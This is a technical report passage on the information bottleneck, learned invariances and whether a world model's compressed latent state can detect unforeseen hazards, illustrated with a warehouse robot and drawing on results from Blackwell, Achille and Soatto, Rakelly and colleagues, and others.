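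### Rare warnings and unreliable warnings

People often shorten the argument about compression to "rare hazards go first". The bottleneck does not imply this, as another original calculation shows. Suppose a warning lamp lights up in one of every 10,000 situations. A shelf always collapses after the lamp lights up, and never collapses otherwise. Knowing whether the lamp is on is then worth

−0.0001 log₂ 0.0001 − 0.9999 log₂ 0.9999 ≈ 0.0015 bits

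about the future, and recording it also costs 0.0015 bits. The cost is so low because I(X;Z) is an average over all situations, and in nearly all of them the lamp is off, as anyone would have guessed. Benefit and cost are equal, so the encoder keeps the lamp at any β above 1. The ratio of Wu and colleagues agrees. With the lit lamp as the group Ω, the ratio is 9,999 divided by 9,999. They also prove that the threshold is exactly 1 whenever the observations determine a target of this kind.

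The fan's hum carried 0.007 bits of relevant information, about five times as much as the lamp. But at β = 10 an ideal encoder keeps the lamp and drops the hum, because even a faint copy of the hum takes 100 times as many bits to store as it provides in relevant information.

The threshold depends heavily on how reliable the warning is. If the shelf collapses after half of the lamp's warnings, the threshold rises to about 2. If it collapses after one warning in a hundred, the threshold is about 100, and an encoder with β = 10 drops the lamp. Many warnings that people take seriously are this unreliable. A smell of gas is seldom followed by an explosion, but people leave the building anyway because an explosion would be so bad. The bottleneck objective has no term for how bad an outcome is, so a warning of a falling cushion counts as much as an equally reliable warning of a falling engine block.

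Rare details still tend to disappear in practice, for reasons the ideal solution leaves out. One reason is that the training data may contain too few examples. In a training set of 10,000 independent situations, the lamp has a 37% chance of never lighting up. A million situations would contain about 100 examples, which a large network might or might not learn.

Imperfect optimisation can also cause details to be dropped. At β = 10, keeping the forklift's speed improves the objective by 8.6, keeping dampness improves it by 0.5, and keeping the lamp improves it by 0.013, or about 0.15% of the total. A training run that ends within 1% of the best possible score, which most engineers would consider excellent, could therefore have missed the lamp entirely.

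These two kinds of loss need different remedies. Showing the network more examples of the lamp, or giving those examples more weight, can make up for its rarity. More recordings of the fan would not preserve the hum, because its threshold of 100 applies even to an encoder that has been given all the probabilities. A designer would have to raise β or change the target to keep the hum.

### Details that are independent of the target

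Some details predict nothing about the target. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, call a variable N a nuisance if it affects the observations but is independent of the target, I(N;Y) = 0. Typical examples are the position and rotation of an object in a picture when the task is to name the object. They prove that if Z is sufficient for Y, then

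I(Z;N) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(X;Y)

The right-hand side is the surplus, the number of bits that the latent state keeps about the observations beyond what the target requires. The nuisance has to fit into this surplus. The proof takes three steps:

1. N and Y can influence Z only through X, so Z cannot carry more information about the two of them together than it does about X.
2. N and Y are independent, so the information that Z carries about the pair is at least I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y).
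3. Z is sufficient, so I(Z;Y) equals I(X;Y). Subtracting it from both sides gives the inequality.

In the warehouse, the cracks account for eight bits and the paint is independent of them. A sufficient latent state with 20 bits can therefore hold at most 12 bits about the paint, and one with exactly eight bits can't hold any. Among sufficient encoders, the one with the fewest bits is thus also the most invariant to nuisances. *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning* (2017) states the same result for systems that have to act.

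Achille and Soatto present the removal of nuisances as an advantage, because it prevents a classifier from relying on coincidences between nuisances and labels. For hazards outside the target, this removal is the bottleneck's best support for the selection premise. Even if the paint turns out to be flammable, it is a nuisance for the target "which shelves will drop their loads". A minimal sufficient encoder for that target would contain no information about the paint, and perfect training would guarantee this.

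A detail can meet the definition of a nuisance for an outcome even if the outcome depends on it. Suppose a pipe leaks whenever exactly one of its two valves is open, and each valve is open half the time, independently of the other. Knowing only the left valve's position doesn't change the probability of a leak, so that position is a nuisance for leaks. The minimal sufficient encoder stores one bit, which records whether the pipe is leaking. A robot with this encoder would have a record that the pipe is leaking but not of which valve is open.

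Independence also depends on the particular data set. If the warehouse used flammable paint mainly on old shelves, and old shelves crack more often, the list of cracks would carry some information about the paint. The inequality would no longer apply, and the robot would have a weak, unplanned clue about fire risk.

An encoder with surplus bits may also hold information about the paint. Achille and Soatto show that some nuisance always accounts for the surplus to within H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the target that remains after seeing the observations. So surplus bits always describe something other than the target. The theorem doesn't specify what they describe, and researchers dispute whether real networks discard their surplus.

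### Where the formalism stops fitting

Tishby and colleagues assume that the joint probabilities of X and Y are known, and they set aside the problem of estimating them from samples in a footnote. This is a large assumption for safety, because all the thresholds above depend on those probabilities, which change if the robot moves to a new building. A lamp that isn't connected to anything in the training warehouse provides zero bits of relevant information there. If the same lamp signals a fire in the next warehouse, an encoder that was optimal for the old one may well ignore it.

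*Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) shows that the trade-off curve consists of two straight lines when the observations fully determine the target. Information about the target rises by one bit for each bit the latent state keeps about the observations, until the latent state contains the whole target, and the curve is flat from there on. Any β above 1 selects the corner where the lines meet, so the encoder keeps everything about the target and nothing else, while any β below 1 makes it keep nothing. The shelves are an example, since the visible cracks determine which loads will fall. If the encoder were penalized for each bit it kept, instead of being limited to 32 values, the ideal encoder would keep either all eight cracks or none of them, so it would not drop any crack before the others.

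Every point on the straight slope can also be reached by an encoder that discards information at random. A robot could record all eight shelves five-eighths of the time and store a blank the rest of the time. It would keep five bits on average, the same as if it always recorded the same five shelves, and the bottleneck objective gives both encoders the same score. Always recording the same five shelves leaves the robot with no information about the other three. Recording at random sometimes leaves it with no information about any shelf, but the blank shows when this has happened. Kolchinsky and colleagues conclude that choosing a useful summary requires some other measure of quality. They show that the same problems arise, approximately, when the observations almost determine the target.

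They confirmed this by training networks to recognise all ten handwritten digits. At every value of the trade-off parameter β they tried, they found one of three kinds of encoder: one that hardly compressed, one with a separate cluster for each digit, or one that put everything in a single cluster. In theory the collapse to a single cluster happens at β = 1, but in training it happened at about 2.2 (0.45 in their notation, which attaches the parameter to the other term and so inverts it). As in the experiments with zeros and ones, the trained networks lost the information about the target at a higher β than the theory predicts.

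A modified objective, which squares the penalty term, produced the stages in between. In one run, the encoder had three clusters: the digit 1, the digit 7, and the other eight digits together. Further runs with the same settings grouped the digits differently. All ten digits are about equally common, so any split into groups of one, one and eight scores about the same, and chance largely determined which distinctions survived. Two robots trained this way on the same data could therefore miss different details.

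World models raise a more basic problem, because their training losses are not the bottleneck objective. In LeWorldModel's loss, neither the prediction error nor the Gaussian penalty penalizes keeping more bits about the observations. The loss also has no fixed target Y, because the target is the encoder's own description of the next frame. A detail can therefore vanish from both the description and the target without increasing the prediction error. In the bottleneck, by contrast, dropping a detail that helps predict Y always lowers the benefit.

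Saanum, Dayan and Schulz (2024), in *Simplifying Latent Dynamics with Softly State-Invariant World Models*, use a method somewhat closer to the information bottleneck. Their model computes a small code from the latent state and the action, and uses it to predict how the latent state will change. The loss is the squared prediction error plus β times the squared length of the code. The length stands in for the mutual information between the latent state and the predicted change, so the penalty applies to the prediction step and not to the latent state. They note that this still encourages the encoder to leave out features that are hard to predict from little information. Like LeCun, they need extra measures to stop the encoder from giving every observation the same latent state.

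Latent-prediction losses also favor predictable detail, as the bottleneck does. If a feature with a variance of 1 has a correlation of 0.9 between one frame and the next, it adds at least 0.19 to the average squared error of a linear predictor. With a correlation of 0.1, it adds at least 0.99. An encoder that has to fill its vector can therefore lower the loss by choosing the steadier feature. But the bottleneck's 1/ρ² thresholds do not apply to these losses, and the two approaches can favor different details. For example, a spark may be impossible to predict and still be a strong sign that a fire will follow. A bottleneck encoder whose target is the next frame should keep the spark, because only its value for predicting what follows counts. In a latent-prediction loss, the spark also adds to the error in the frame where it first appears, and the encoder can avoid that error by ignoring sparks.

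## Hazards not known in advance: can any invariance be safe against all of them?

For an encoder trained to predict one target, an unforeseen hazard is like a second target introduced after training has fixed which situations the encoder maps to the same representation. The strong conclusion is that for every learned invariance, some such hazard depends on a difference the encoder ignores.

Researchers have studied a milder version of the problem, in which an encoder is trained without a specific task in mind and later used for one. Their results show how standard training objectives lose details needed for an ordinary task.

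### Tasks chosen after training

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls a latent state control sufficient if an agent that sees only the latent state can do as well as one that has the full history of its interactions. The definition refers to one stated decision problem. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, asked which training objectives guarantee a latent state that is good enough for any reward somebody might choose later. Writing Z for the current latent state, A for the action and Z′ for a later latent state, they compared three quantities that an encoder can maximise:

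- Forward information, I(Z′;Z,A), is high if the current latent state and the action together predict the next latent state.
- State-only information, I(Z′;Z), leaves out the action.
- Inverse information, I(A;Z′|Z), is high if the two latent states reveal which action the agent took between them.

They proved that maximising forward information is enough for every reward that depends only on the state of the environment. They found counterexamples for the other two objectives.

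The counterexample for state-only information has four states and two actions. At one junction, a robot reaches its charger by turning left and a dead end by turning right. At another junction, the turns have the opposite effects. From the charger or the dead end, a left turn leads to the first junction and a right turn to the second. If the robot turns at random during training, each junction leads to the charger half the time. State-only information is therefore the same whether an encoder merges the junctions or separates them (exactly 1 bit, by an original calculation). But a robot that cannot tell the junctions apart has to guess which way to turn, and Rakelly and colleagues found that it earns half the best possible return. Forward information does distinguish the two encoders. It is 2 bits if the encoder separates the junctions and 1 bit if it merges them, because the robot can predict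 where a turn from a junction leads only if it knows which junction it is at.

Inverse information fails because an encoder can maximise it and still drop things that the agent does not control. In an example from Rakelly and colleagues, a self-driving car's encoder may drop the colour of a traffic light because the colour does not help to identify the car's last action, and the car may then run a red light. Requiring the latent state to predict the immediate reward as well does not always fix this. This failure is worrying for safety because many hazards are outside an agent's control.

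Rakelly and colleagues tested the theory on a simple video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained each encoder on 50,000 random moves, froze it, and then trained an agent on its output. The inverse-information encoder recorded the fruit's position poorly, and its agents learned more slowly and scored lower. In a second version, the paddle had a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit. The agent's action determined the gripper's next position, so the gripper's current position did not help to predict the next one. When they tried to read the gripper's position from the state-only encoder, they did about as well as chance. The forward-information encoder worked in both versions.

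LeWorldModel's predictor also uses the agent's action, so its training most resembles the forward objective, although the proof does not carry over directly to a squared-error loss. The positive result covers every reward on the state, but it does not refute the strong conclusion, because forward information reaches its maximum only if the latent state keeps everything predictable about the environment. The encoder can drop little besides noise that appears afresh at every step. Rakelly and colleagues also assume that the encoder sees the full state, that the training data reach every state, and that the encoder has enough capacity. They warn that an encoder with limited capacity might store a moving background instead of the fruit. They conjecture that no smaller latent state would be good enough for every task.

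The proof has another gap that matters for hazards. If the reward depends on the action as well as the state, a forward encoder can drop a brief signal that shows which action is safe now but carries no information about the next state.

### Details that only one view contains

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*, proved a related result about encoders that learn from pairs of views. In contrastive learning, the views might be two random crops of one photograph, with the colours altered, and the encoder learns to give them codes that carry as much information about each other as possible. All the guidance about one view, v₁, therefore comes from the other, v₂. A minimal sufficient code z₁ keeps what v₁ reveals about v₂ and drops everything else. For any later task T, they proved that

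I(v₁;T) = I(z₁;T) + I(v₁;T|v₂)

The last term is the information about the task that v₁ contains and v₂ lacks, and the code loses all of it. Suppose v₁ is a camera view of a gas gauge and eight shelves, each cracked or intact, and v₂ is a view of only the shelves. The gauge reads high half the time, independently of the cracks. A minimal sufficient code stores eight bits about the cracks and nothing about the gauge. If the later task is to sound a gas alarm, the code lacks the one bit the task needs, even though v₁ contained it.

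To test the theorem, Wang, Guo and colleagues trained SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They froze the encoder and fitted a linear classifier to its codes for each of several other image collections. They then repeated the training with an extra term that rewards codes from which a network can reconstruct the original image.

| Test collection | Accuracy with SimCLR | Accuracy with reconstruction added |
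|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 85.8% | 85.8% |
| Traffic signs | 92.4% | 95.8% |
| Flowers | 42.8% | 54.2% |
| Birds | 8.9% | 10.9% |

The extra term made no difference on CIFAR10, the collection used for training, but helped on the others, as the theorem would predict if the two views share all the information needed to classify CIFAR10 images but not all the information needed to classify flowers. Longer training raised accuracy on CIFAR10 and lowered the average on the other collections. The extra term helped less with an encoder trained on ImageNet, a far larger collection, raising accuracy on flowers from 93.5% to 94.5%. The scores cannot establish how many bits the encoders lost, because a linear classifier finds only information that can be read out linearly. Wang, Guo and colleagues assume that the views don't share everything the task requires, and acknowledge that this may not hold for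 tasks on the training collection.

Both results are several years older than LeWorldModel, but they apply to its basic design. Successive frames act as two views of one scene, so a detail that appears in one frame and has no bearing on the next may be discarded. But neither result directly tests the strong conclusion, which covers hazards that nobody could name before training, because the fruit and flower tasks would have been easy to name in advance.

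### A hazard for every fiber

If an encoder maps two different situations, a and b, to the same latent state, some possible hazard is present in a and absent in b. An alarm that reads only the latent state receives the same input in both situations, so it either misses the hazard in a or gives a false alarm in b. Adding randomness doesn't help, because an alarm that sounds with probability p is wrong with probability 1 − p in a and p in b, and these always add up to one.

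If an encoder merges any two states, we can define a hazard that is present in one and absent in the other, so it is almost true by definition that no invariance is safe against every possible hazard. But this argument chooses the hazard after the encoder, and each invariance may need a different hazard. Some encoder could capture any single yes/no hazard, because one well-chosen bit would be enough. After an accident, investigators can therefore always name a bit that the latent state should have held, even if nobody had any reason to store it beforehand.

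A missing bit need not cause an accident either, since a cautious robot can treat every situation in the fiber as dangerous.

The construction also counts some differences as hazards when they are not. Suppose a and b are photographs of the same structurally sound shelf that differ only in random camera noise. A hazard defined as "present in a and absent in b" would then correspond to nothing in the warehouse. A more careful version has to define hazards by the state of the world.

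### Blackwell's theorem

A 1951 theorem by the statistician David Blackwell gives the conditions under which one source of information is at least as good as another for every purpose. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) extended it to sources with infinitely many outcomes.

Let θ be the true state of the world. A source of information produces signals, with probabilities that depend on θ. A decision problem consists of some possible actions, a loss for each action in each state, and the decision-maker's initial beliefs about θ. According to *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the following two conditions are equivalent:

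- Every decision-maker, with any initial beliefs and any losses, does at least as well with source σ as with source σ′.
- σ′ is a garbling of σ, which means that somebody who has only a signal from σ can produce a signal from σ′ by adding randomness.

The latent state Z is a garbling of the observations X, because the encoder computes Z from X. So X is never worse than Z for making decisions. For Z to be as good as X in every decision problem, X would also have to be a garbling of Z. This means that someone with only Z could generate fake observations with the same probabilities as real ones in every state of the world.

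This is possible for the ten coin tosses, where the number of heads is sufficient. Someone who knows only that there were seven heads can write down seven heads and three tails in a random order. Whatever the coin's bias, this produces each sequence exactly as often as real tosses would.

For an encoder, the condition amounts to sufficiency for the whole state of the world. Suppose fake observations X̃, generated from Z, have the right probabilities in every state. They then carry as much information about θ as the real ones do, and the data-processing inequality gives

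I(X;θ) = I(X̃;θ) ≤ I(Z;θ) ≤ I(X;θ)

Both ends are equal, so I(Z;θ) = I(X;θ). Conversely, if Z is sufficient for θ, the distribution of X given Z does not depend on θ, so anyone can draw simulated observations from it without knowing θ.

An encoder that loses any information about the world must therefore do worse in some decision problem. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) prove this part of the theorem geometrically. Applied to an encoder, the argument runs as follows:

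1. Describe each strategy by a table that gives the probability of every action in every state. Tossing a coin to choose between two strategies produces another strategy, so the tables that somebody can achieve with Z form a convex set, one without dents or holes.
2. Let the possible actions be announcements of what the observation was. Somebody who has X can always announce the truth. If somebody with only Z could match the resulting table, their method of choosing announcements would generate X from Z, so X would be a garbling of Z.
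3. If nobody with only Z can match it, the truthful table lies outside the convex set, and a flat surface separates the two. The equation of that surface assigns a number to each combination of state and action. If these numbers are payoffs, somebody with X earns strictly more than anybody with only Z.

Many pairs of encoders are not comparable in this way. For example, one five-bit scheme for the warehouse records five shelves exactly, and the other uses a Hamming code. Neither is a garbling of the other, so each is better for some decisions.

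The theorem also has an exception for harmless invariances. If the grain in a photograph has the same probabilities in every state of the world, anyone can add fake grain to what the encoder keeps, so ignoring the grain is safe against every hazard. But whether grain is harmless in this sense depends on facts about the world. A camera sensor produces more grain as it heats up, so unusually heavy grain might be an early sign of fire.

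### A robot that learns its task late

Blackwell's theorem covers every decision problem, but a robot will face only a few. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a forum post by John Wentworth (2021), specifies a smaller collection of problems for which the robot must still keep everything. The post revises a claim by the cyberneticians Conant and Ashby that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. Wentworth argues that they proved something much weaker, since their result covers a regulator that just copies its input.

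In his version, a regulator receives observations X of a system and stores a summary of them. Later it receives a message that determines which "game" it has to play, meaning which decision problem it faces. It then acts on the basis of the summary and the message. Wentworth makes four assumptions:

1. The regulator acts optimally.
2. Information arrives in two stages, so the regulator has to store something in between.
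3. The summary is as small as optimal play allows.
4. The set of games is rich enough. If two observations justify different beliefs about the system, at least one game has a different best strategy under each.

The summary must then be equivalent to the posterior, which is the probability of each state of the system given the observations. Two observations with the same posterior call for the same strategy in every game, so the smallest summary merges them. If two observations have different posteriors, some game requires a different strategy for each, so the summary has to separate them.

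Eight simple games, one per shelf, are enough for the warehouse. Suppose a robot drives past the eight shelves, and a dispatcher then names one shelf and asks the robot to choose between driving under it and taking a detour. Any two different crack patterns require different answers for at least one shelf. The robot therefore needs all eight bits, even though each request uses only one. With a five-bit latent state, it must get some requests wrong.

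If the robot can only estimate the probability of a crack, the games also determine how precisely it has to remember its estimate. If the detour is always the same length, the robot only has to store whether the probability is above or below a fixed threshold. If the dispatcher announces the length only later, and it could be anything, the robot has to store the probability itself.

The richness condition is more demanding than it may appear. According to a correction in the comments on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a feature of the system can affect the outcome without changing the best strategy, and the regulator need not remember such a feature. For example, a leak might ruin the floor whatever the robot does. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A “Good Regulator Theorem” for Embodied Agents*, note that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with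 no apparent model, which suggests that Conant and Ashby's theorem does not easily generalise. *General agents contain world models* (2025), however, supports Wentworth's general idea. It shows how to extract a world model from an agent's policy, and that an agent needs a more accurate model to perform better or achieve more complex goals.

This does not imply that a trained network will store the full posterior. Another comment suggests that training pushes a network to store whatever has affected its performance so far. An unforeseen hazard is a game the network never played, so its performance never depended on the details relevant to it.

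Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, measured an effect of this kind in a world model resembling DreamerV3. The training images contained four hidden quantities and a conspicuous distraction. When the training target supplied one, two, three or four independent predictions about these quantities, the latent state stored that many of them. With a single value as the target, Vakalis could recover only about 10% of the variation in the four quantities from the latent state, compared with about 77% when the target covered all four. This experiment used an artificial environment with linear targets. In other tests, the model stored a quantity without help from the target, because reconstructing the image or remembering earlier frames already required it. The latent state may therefore still hold some information about a hazard that no target covers, but only if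 some other part of training needs the same information.

### Counting hazards

A yes/no hazard for the warehouse is a set of crack patterns that lead to harm. With 256 patterns there are 2²⁵⁶ such sets, or about 10⁷⁷. An alarm that reads a five-bit latent state can be right in every case only if each fiber lies entirely inside the set or entirely outside it. With 32 fibers, this is true of 2³² sets, about four billion. The fraction of hazards that the encoder preserves is therefore

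2³² / 2²⁵⁶ = 2⁻²²⁴ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁶⁸

This figure hardly improves until capacity reaches eight bits. A seven-bit latent state preserves 2¹²⁸ hazards, about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ of the total. Even an encoder that merges just one pair of patterns loses half of all hazards, those that include exactly one of the two.

An imperfect alarm could still be useful, but only slightly if the hazard is a random set of patterns. The best it can do is give each fiber of eight patterns the answer that is right for most of them. By an original calculation, it would then be right about 64% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

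These numbers resemble the no-free-lunch theorems in machine learning, under which no learning method beats any other when averaged over all conceivable problems. The usual reply, that real problems are not a random sample of the conceivable ones, applies here too. A typical set among the 2²⁵⁶ contains about 128 crack patterns with nothing in common. For a physical process to cause harm in exactly those cases, its effect would have to depend on the state of all eight shelves in a way that only a long table could describe, and falling loads and fires don't work like that. In any given language, fewer than 2⁴¹ hazards (about two trillion) have a description of 40 bits or less, so hazards that follow a short rule are a tiny fraction of the total.

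The reply is right about the count. The figure of 4 × 10⁻⁶⁸ does not mean that a robot with five bits is almost helpless, because nearly all the hazards it cannot detect will never exist.

But even if we accept the reply, the five-bit robot can still miss ordinary physical hazards, such as "Shelf 3 drops its load." There are eight hazards of this form. If an alarm could always answer correctly for all eight, its answers would identify the crack pattern, which five bits cannot do. Any five-bit encoder therefore leaves at least one of the eight partly invisible, and the Hamming code leaves seven.

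Even if we exclude bizarre hazards, an invariance is safe only if none of the remaining hazards depends on the difference that the encoder discards.

### The best features for an average hazard

A designer who cannot protect against every hazard might aim to do well on average. Huang, Makur and colleagues (2019) solve a problem of this type in *On Universal Features for High-Dimensional Learning and Inference*. A hidden attribute is drawn at random. It could be a slow fault in a building that makes some futures slightly more common. The designer knows the joint probabilities of the observations X and the future Y, but has to choose k features of X before learning the attribute. The designer then tests for the attribute using those features of many observations. The best features make the probability of error fall fastest, on average, as observations accumulate.

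To find them, Huang and colleagues divide each joint probability by √(P(x)P(y)) and arrange the results in a matrix. The singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a matrix into independent parts, then splits the relationship between observations and future into pairs of features:

P(x,y) = P(x)P(y)[1 + σ₁f₁(x)g₁(y) + σ₂f₂(x)g₂(y) + …]

Here fᵢ is a feature of the observations, gᵢ is a feature of the future, and σᵢ is the correlation between them. The pairs are ordered from the strongest correlation to the weakest, and the best k features are the first k. For an attribute of the future, errors then fall at a rate proportional to σ₁² + … + σₖ². Huang and colleagues show that the same features solve a version of the information bottleneck, which also favours strong correlations.

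Suppose a robot can see three independent warning lights, each on half the time. Each light predicts a different event that also happens half the time, with correlations of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. A designer who can keep only two features should keep the two strongest lights. By this report's own calculation, they achieve 82% of the average rate possible with every light and every combination of lights. Adding the weakest light would contribute less than 1%. But if the attribute affects only the event that the weakest light predicts, the stored features contain no information about it, and no number of observations will reveal it.

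Huang and colleagues assume that the attribute changes the probabilities only slightly and that every kind of slight change is equally likely. They call the features' optimality "fairly strong" because it does not depend on any other details of how the attribute is drawn. For hazards, however, both assumptions are doubtful. Accidents tend to involve particular things, such as heat, heavy loads and people, and some follow large and sudden changes. Like the bottleneck, the average ignores how bad an outcome is.

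### What a guarantee has to assume

An average-case result assumes a probability distribution over hazards. A guarantee against every hazard in some class requires an assumption about what the class contains. Given such a class, a safe encoder may merge two situations only if every hazard in the class is present in both or absent from both. The coarsest safe encoder merges every such pair.

Suppose the designer can establish that harm in the warehouse depends only on the number of cracked shelves in each aisle. The two counts have 25 possible combinations, which fit in five bits. If a hazard is a set of combinations that cause harm, an encoder that stores the counts preserves the information needed to detect 2²⁵ hazards, about 34 million, almost all of which nobody has described. The designer must know what the hazards can depend on, but does not have to foresee any of them individually.

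If that assumption is wrong, the guarantee fails. Suppose two shelves in the left aisle hold bleach and acid, which give off poisonous gas if both loads fall and mix. The number of cracked shelves in the aisle does not determine whether those two will fall. The encoder has merged the dangerous pattern with harmless ones, so reading the latent state cannot reveal the mistake, and only someone who knows what is on the shelves could find it.

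If we assume nothing about which hazards are possible, an invariance is safe against all of them only if it ignores only pure noise. The objections do not refute this version of the strong conclusion. It applies to a latent state of any size, because it depends on whether the encoder drops information about the world, not how much. It does not imply that a particular robot will ever meet a hazard that its encoder cannot detect.

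## Lost, hard to read, or never constrained: three meanings of "discarded"

The argument has so far taken it for granted that a trained encoder ignores some differences. This is the compression premise, I(X;Z) < H(X), and it looked almost trivial when the comparison was between a vector of 6,144 bits and a picture of 1.2 million. It becomes less trivial on a closer look at trained networks, because "discard" can mean three things:

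- Lost: two situations have exactly the same latent state, so nothing that reads only the latent state can tell them apart.
- Hard to read: the latent states differ, but so slightly that noise, rounding or a simple reader hides the difference.
- Never constrained: the situation is absent from the training data, so the training objective does not determine where the encoder puts it.

"Lost" and "hard to read" describe the latent state and "never constrained" describes training, so a situation that never appeared in training can also be lost or hard to read.

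### Exact loss is rarer than it looks

A model can encode many measurements in a few numbers without losing information. For example, a single number can record which of the warehouse's eight shelves are cracked if a crack in the first shelf adds 1/2, a crack in the second adds 1/4, and so on down to 1/256. Each of the 256 possible crack patterns then produces a different number.

Trained networks tend to keep their training examples apart in the same sense. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) explains that most networks give every example in a dataset its own internal state, for almost any choice of weights. This happens because the dataset is tiny compared with the space of possible inputs, and most activation functions (the functions neurons apply to their weighted inputs) rise steadily over part of their range.

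Mutual information then doesn't depend on what the network has learned. If the inputs are N equally likely pictures and each has its own latent state, I(X;Z) is log₂ N throughout training. If the inputs vary continuously, I(X;Z) is infinite for many common activation functions, because a number with unlimited decimal places can hold unlimited bits. H(X) is infinite too, so the compression premise's comparison of the two is no longer meaningful.

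An encoder's latent state can have infinite mutual information with the input and still be the same for different inputs. Suppose two boxes stand x₁ and x₂ metres along a shelf, and the latent state holds only x₁ + x₂. The sum carries infinitely many bits about the positions, but it is the same for boxes at 1 and 3 metres as for two boxes stacked at 2 metres. Any continuous map into fewer dimensions must merge some points in this way. An encoder that turns the 150,528 numbers of a colour picture into 192 numbers must therefore merge some pictures, although these could be patterns of static that no camera ever records.

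The size of the 6,144-bit vector also does not show that the encoder merges any two situations the robot will actually meet. Some possible pictures must share a vector, because there are far more pictures than vectors. But a camera filming 30 frames a second for a century produces only about 10¹¹ frames, and 37 bits are enough to give each one a different code.

### The dispute over compression during training

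In 2017, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* appeared to show that training itself compressed the input. They trained small networks to give a yes/no label to 4,096 twelve-bit patterns. The layers narrowed from twelve neurons to two, and the activation function was tanh, which flattens out at −1 and 1. To estimate mutual information, they sorted each neuron's output into 30 equal intervals, called bins, and treated outputs in the same bin as identical.

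Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found a short phase in which the layers gained information about the label, then a much longer one in which the layers lost information about the input. They believed this compression was largely why the networks could avoid overfitting, which means memorising the training examples instead of learning the pattern behind them.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the result, but the compression phase disappeared when they replaced tanh with ReLU, a popular activation function that turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. They explained why using a model with a single hidden neuron, which multiplies a bell-curve input by a weight and applies the activation function. To estimate the information, they sorted the neuron's outputs into bins. As the weight grows from zero, the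 outputs spread over more bins and the estimate rises. With tanh, further growth pushes nearly all outputs into the first or last bin, which leaves about one bit. With ReLU, half of the outputs are zero and the rest keep spreading, so the estimate never falls. The bins that produced the effect were used only for measurement and were not part of the network's computation.

In another experiment, Saxe and colleagues trained networks on a task for which only some of the inputs mattered. Information about the irrelevant inputs fell during training, even when total information about the inputs rose throughout. This supports the selection premise, since a hazard that has no bearing on the training target is like an irrelevant input.

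Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, explained that the falling curves reflected clustering and that no information had been lost. With an activation function that always rises, such as tanh, the true mutual information between the network and its 4,096 input patterns stays at 12 bits. With smaller bins, their estimates approached 12 bits. With larger bins, the estimates fell because inputs with the same label moved closer together during training and ended up in the same bin.

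Goldfeld and colleagues trained networks that add random noise to the output of every neuron, so that the mutual information could change. A little noise hardly affected performance. On handwritten digits, a network made about 50 errors both without noise and with noise of standard deviation 0.05. In some of these noisy networks, the information about the input fell during training, and its rises and falls always followed the degree of clustering. Noise makes states that lie close together impossible to tell apart, so clustering causes a real loss of information.

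Geiger reviewed 20 studies of the question and found compression less common than expected. He also found the evidence against a causal link between compression and good performance on new data more convincing than the evidence for one, and concluded that a network does not need to learn a minimal sufficient statistic. Later results still depended on the method. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) had already reported compression using bins that adjust to the network, but *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) found no clear large-scale compression phase. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) still described the findings as inconsistent and attributed this to the difficulty of estimating mutual information.

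Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoided part of this difficulty by using networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1, which makes the mutual information finite. But 10,000 test pictures still gave reliable estimates only for layers of up to about ten neurons. They trained 375 such networks, and in a large majority of the experiments a layer lost at least a quarter of its peak information about the input by the end of training. One network trained on handwritten digits ended with slightly more than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information about the input, so it kept little more than one pattern of zeros and ones for each digit. Most of the information about slant or thickness was therefore permanently lost. More compression did not consistently go with better accuracy.

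The premise that compression discards details is therefore well supported for networks with discrete states, and the same loss could occur in a world model whose latent state is a short list of symbols. In the experiments with real-valued latent states, the states cluster, but this loses information only if something adds noise or rounds the numbers.

### Language models that keep every prompt apart

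Large language models are a striking case of networks that lose nothing in the strict sense. Such a model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a vector at the last position, from which it predicts the next token. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that, under standard conditions, different prompts have different last-position vectors with probability one. "Injective" is the mathematical term for one-to-one. The proof has four steps:

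1. Take any two prompts, and let h(θ) be the squared distance between their vectors when the model has weights θ. The components of a standard transformer are real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes them around every point, so h is real-analytic too.
2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as a curve has no area.
3. For any two prompts, somebody could choose weights that give them different vectors. So h is not zero everywhere, and the weights that make the two prompts collide have no volume.
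4. Random starting weights therefore avoid a collision with probability one. A step of gradient descent (the usual training method) can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it cannot squash a region that has volume into one that has none. Training therefore does not create collisions.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight w and maps the inputs 1 and 2 to tanh(w) and tanh(2w). The two outputs are equal only if w is exactly zero, which a random w never is. The theorem covers all prompts at once because the vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.

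Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions among 100,000 prompts, or about five billion pairs, and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the smallest distance between two prompts' vectors was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. Their algorithm reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error from the internal vectors of GPT-2 Small. It used the vectors at every position in the prompt, and the researchers leave efficient reconstruction from the last vector alone to future work.

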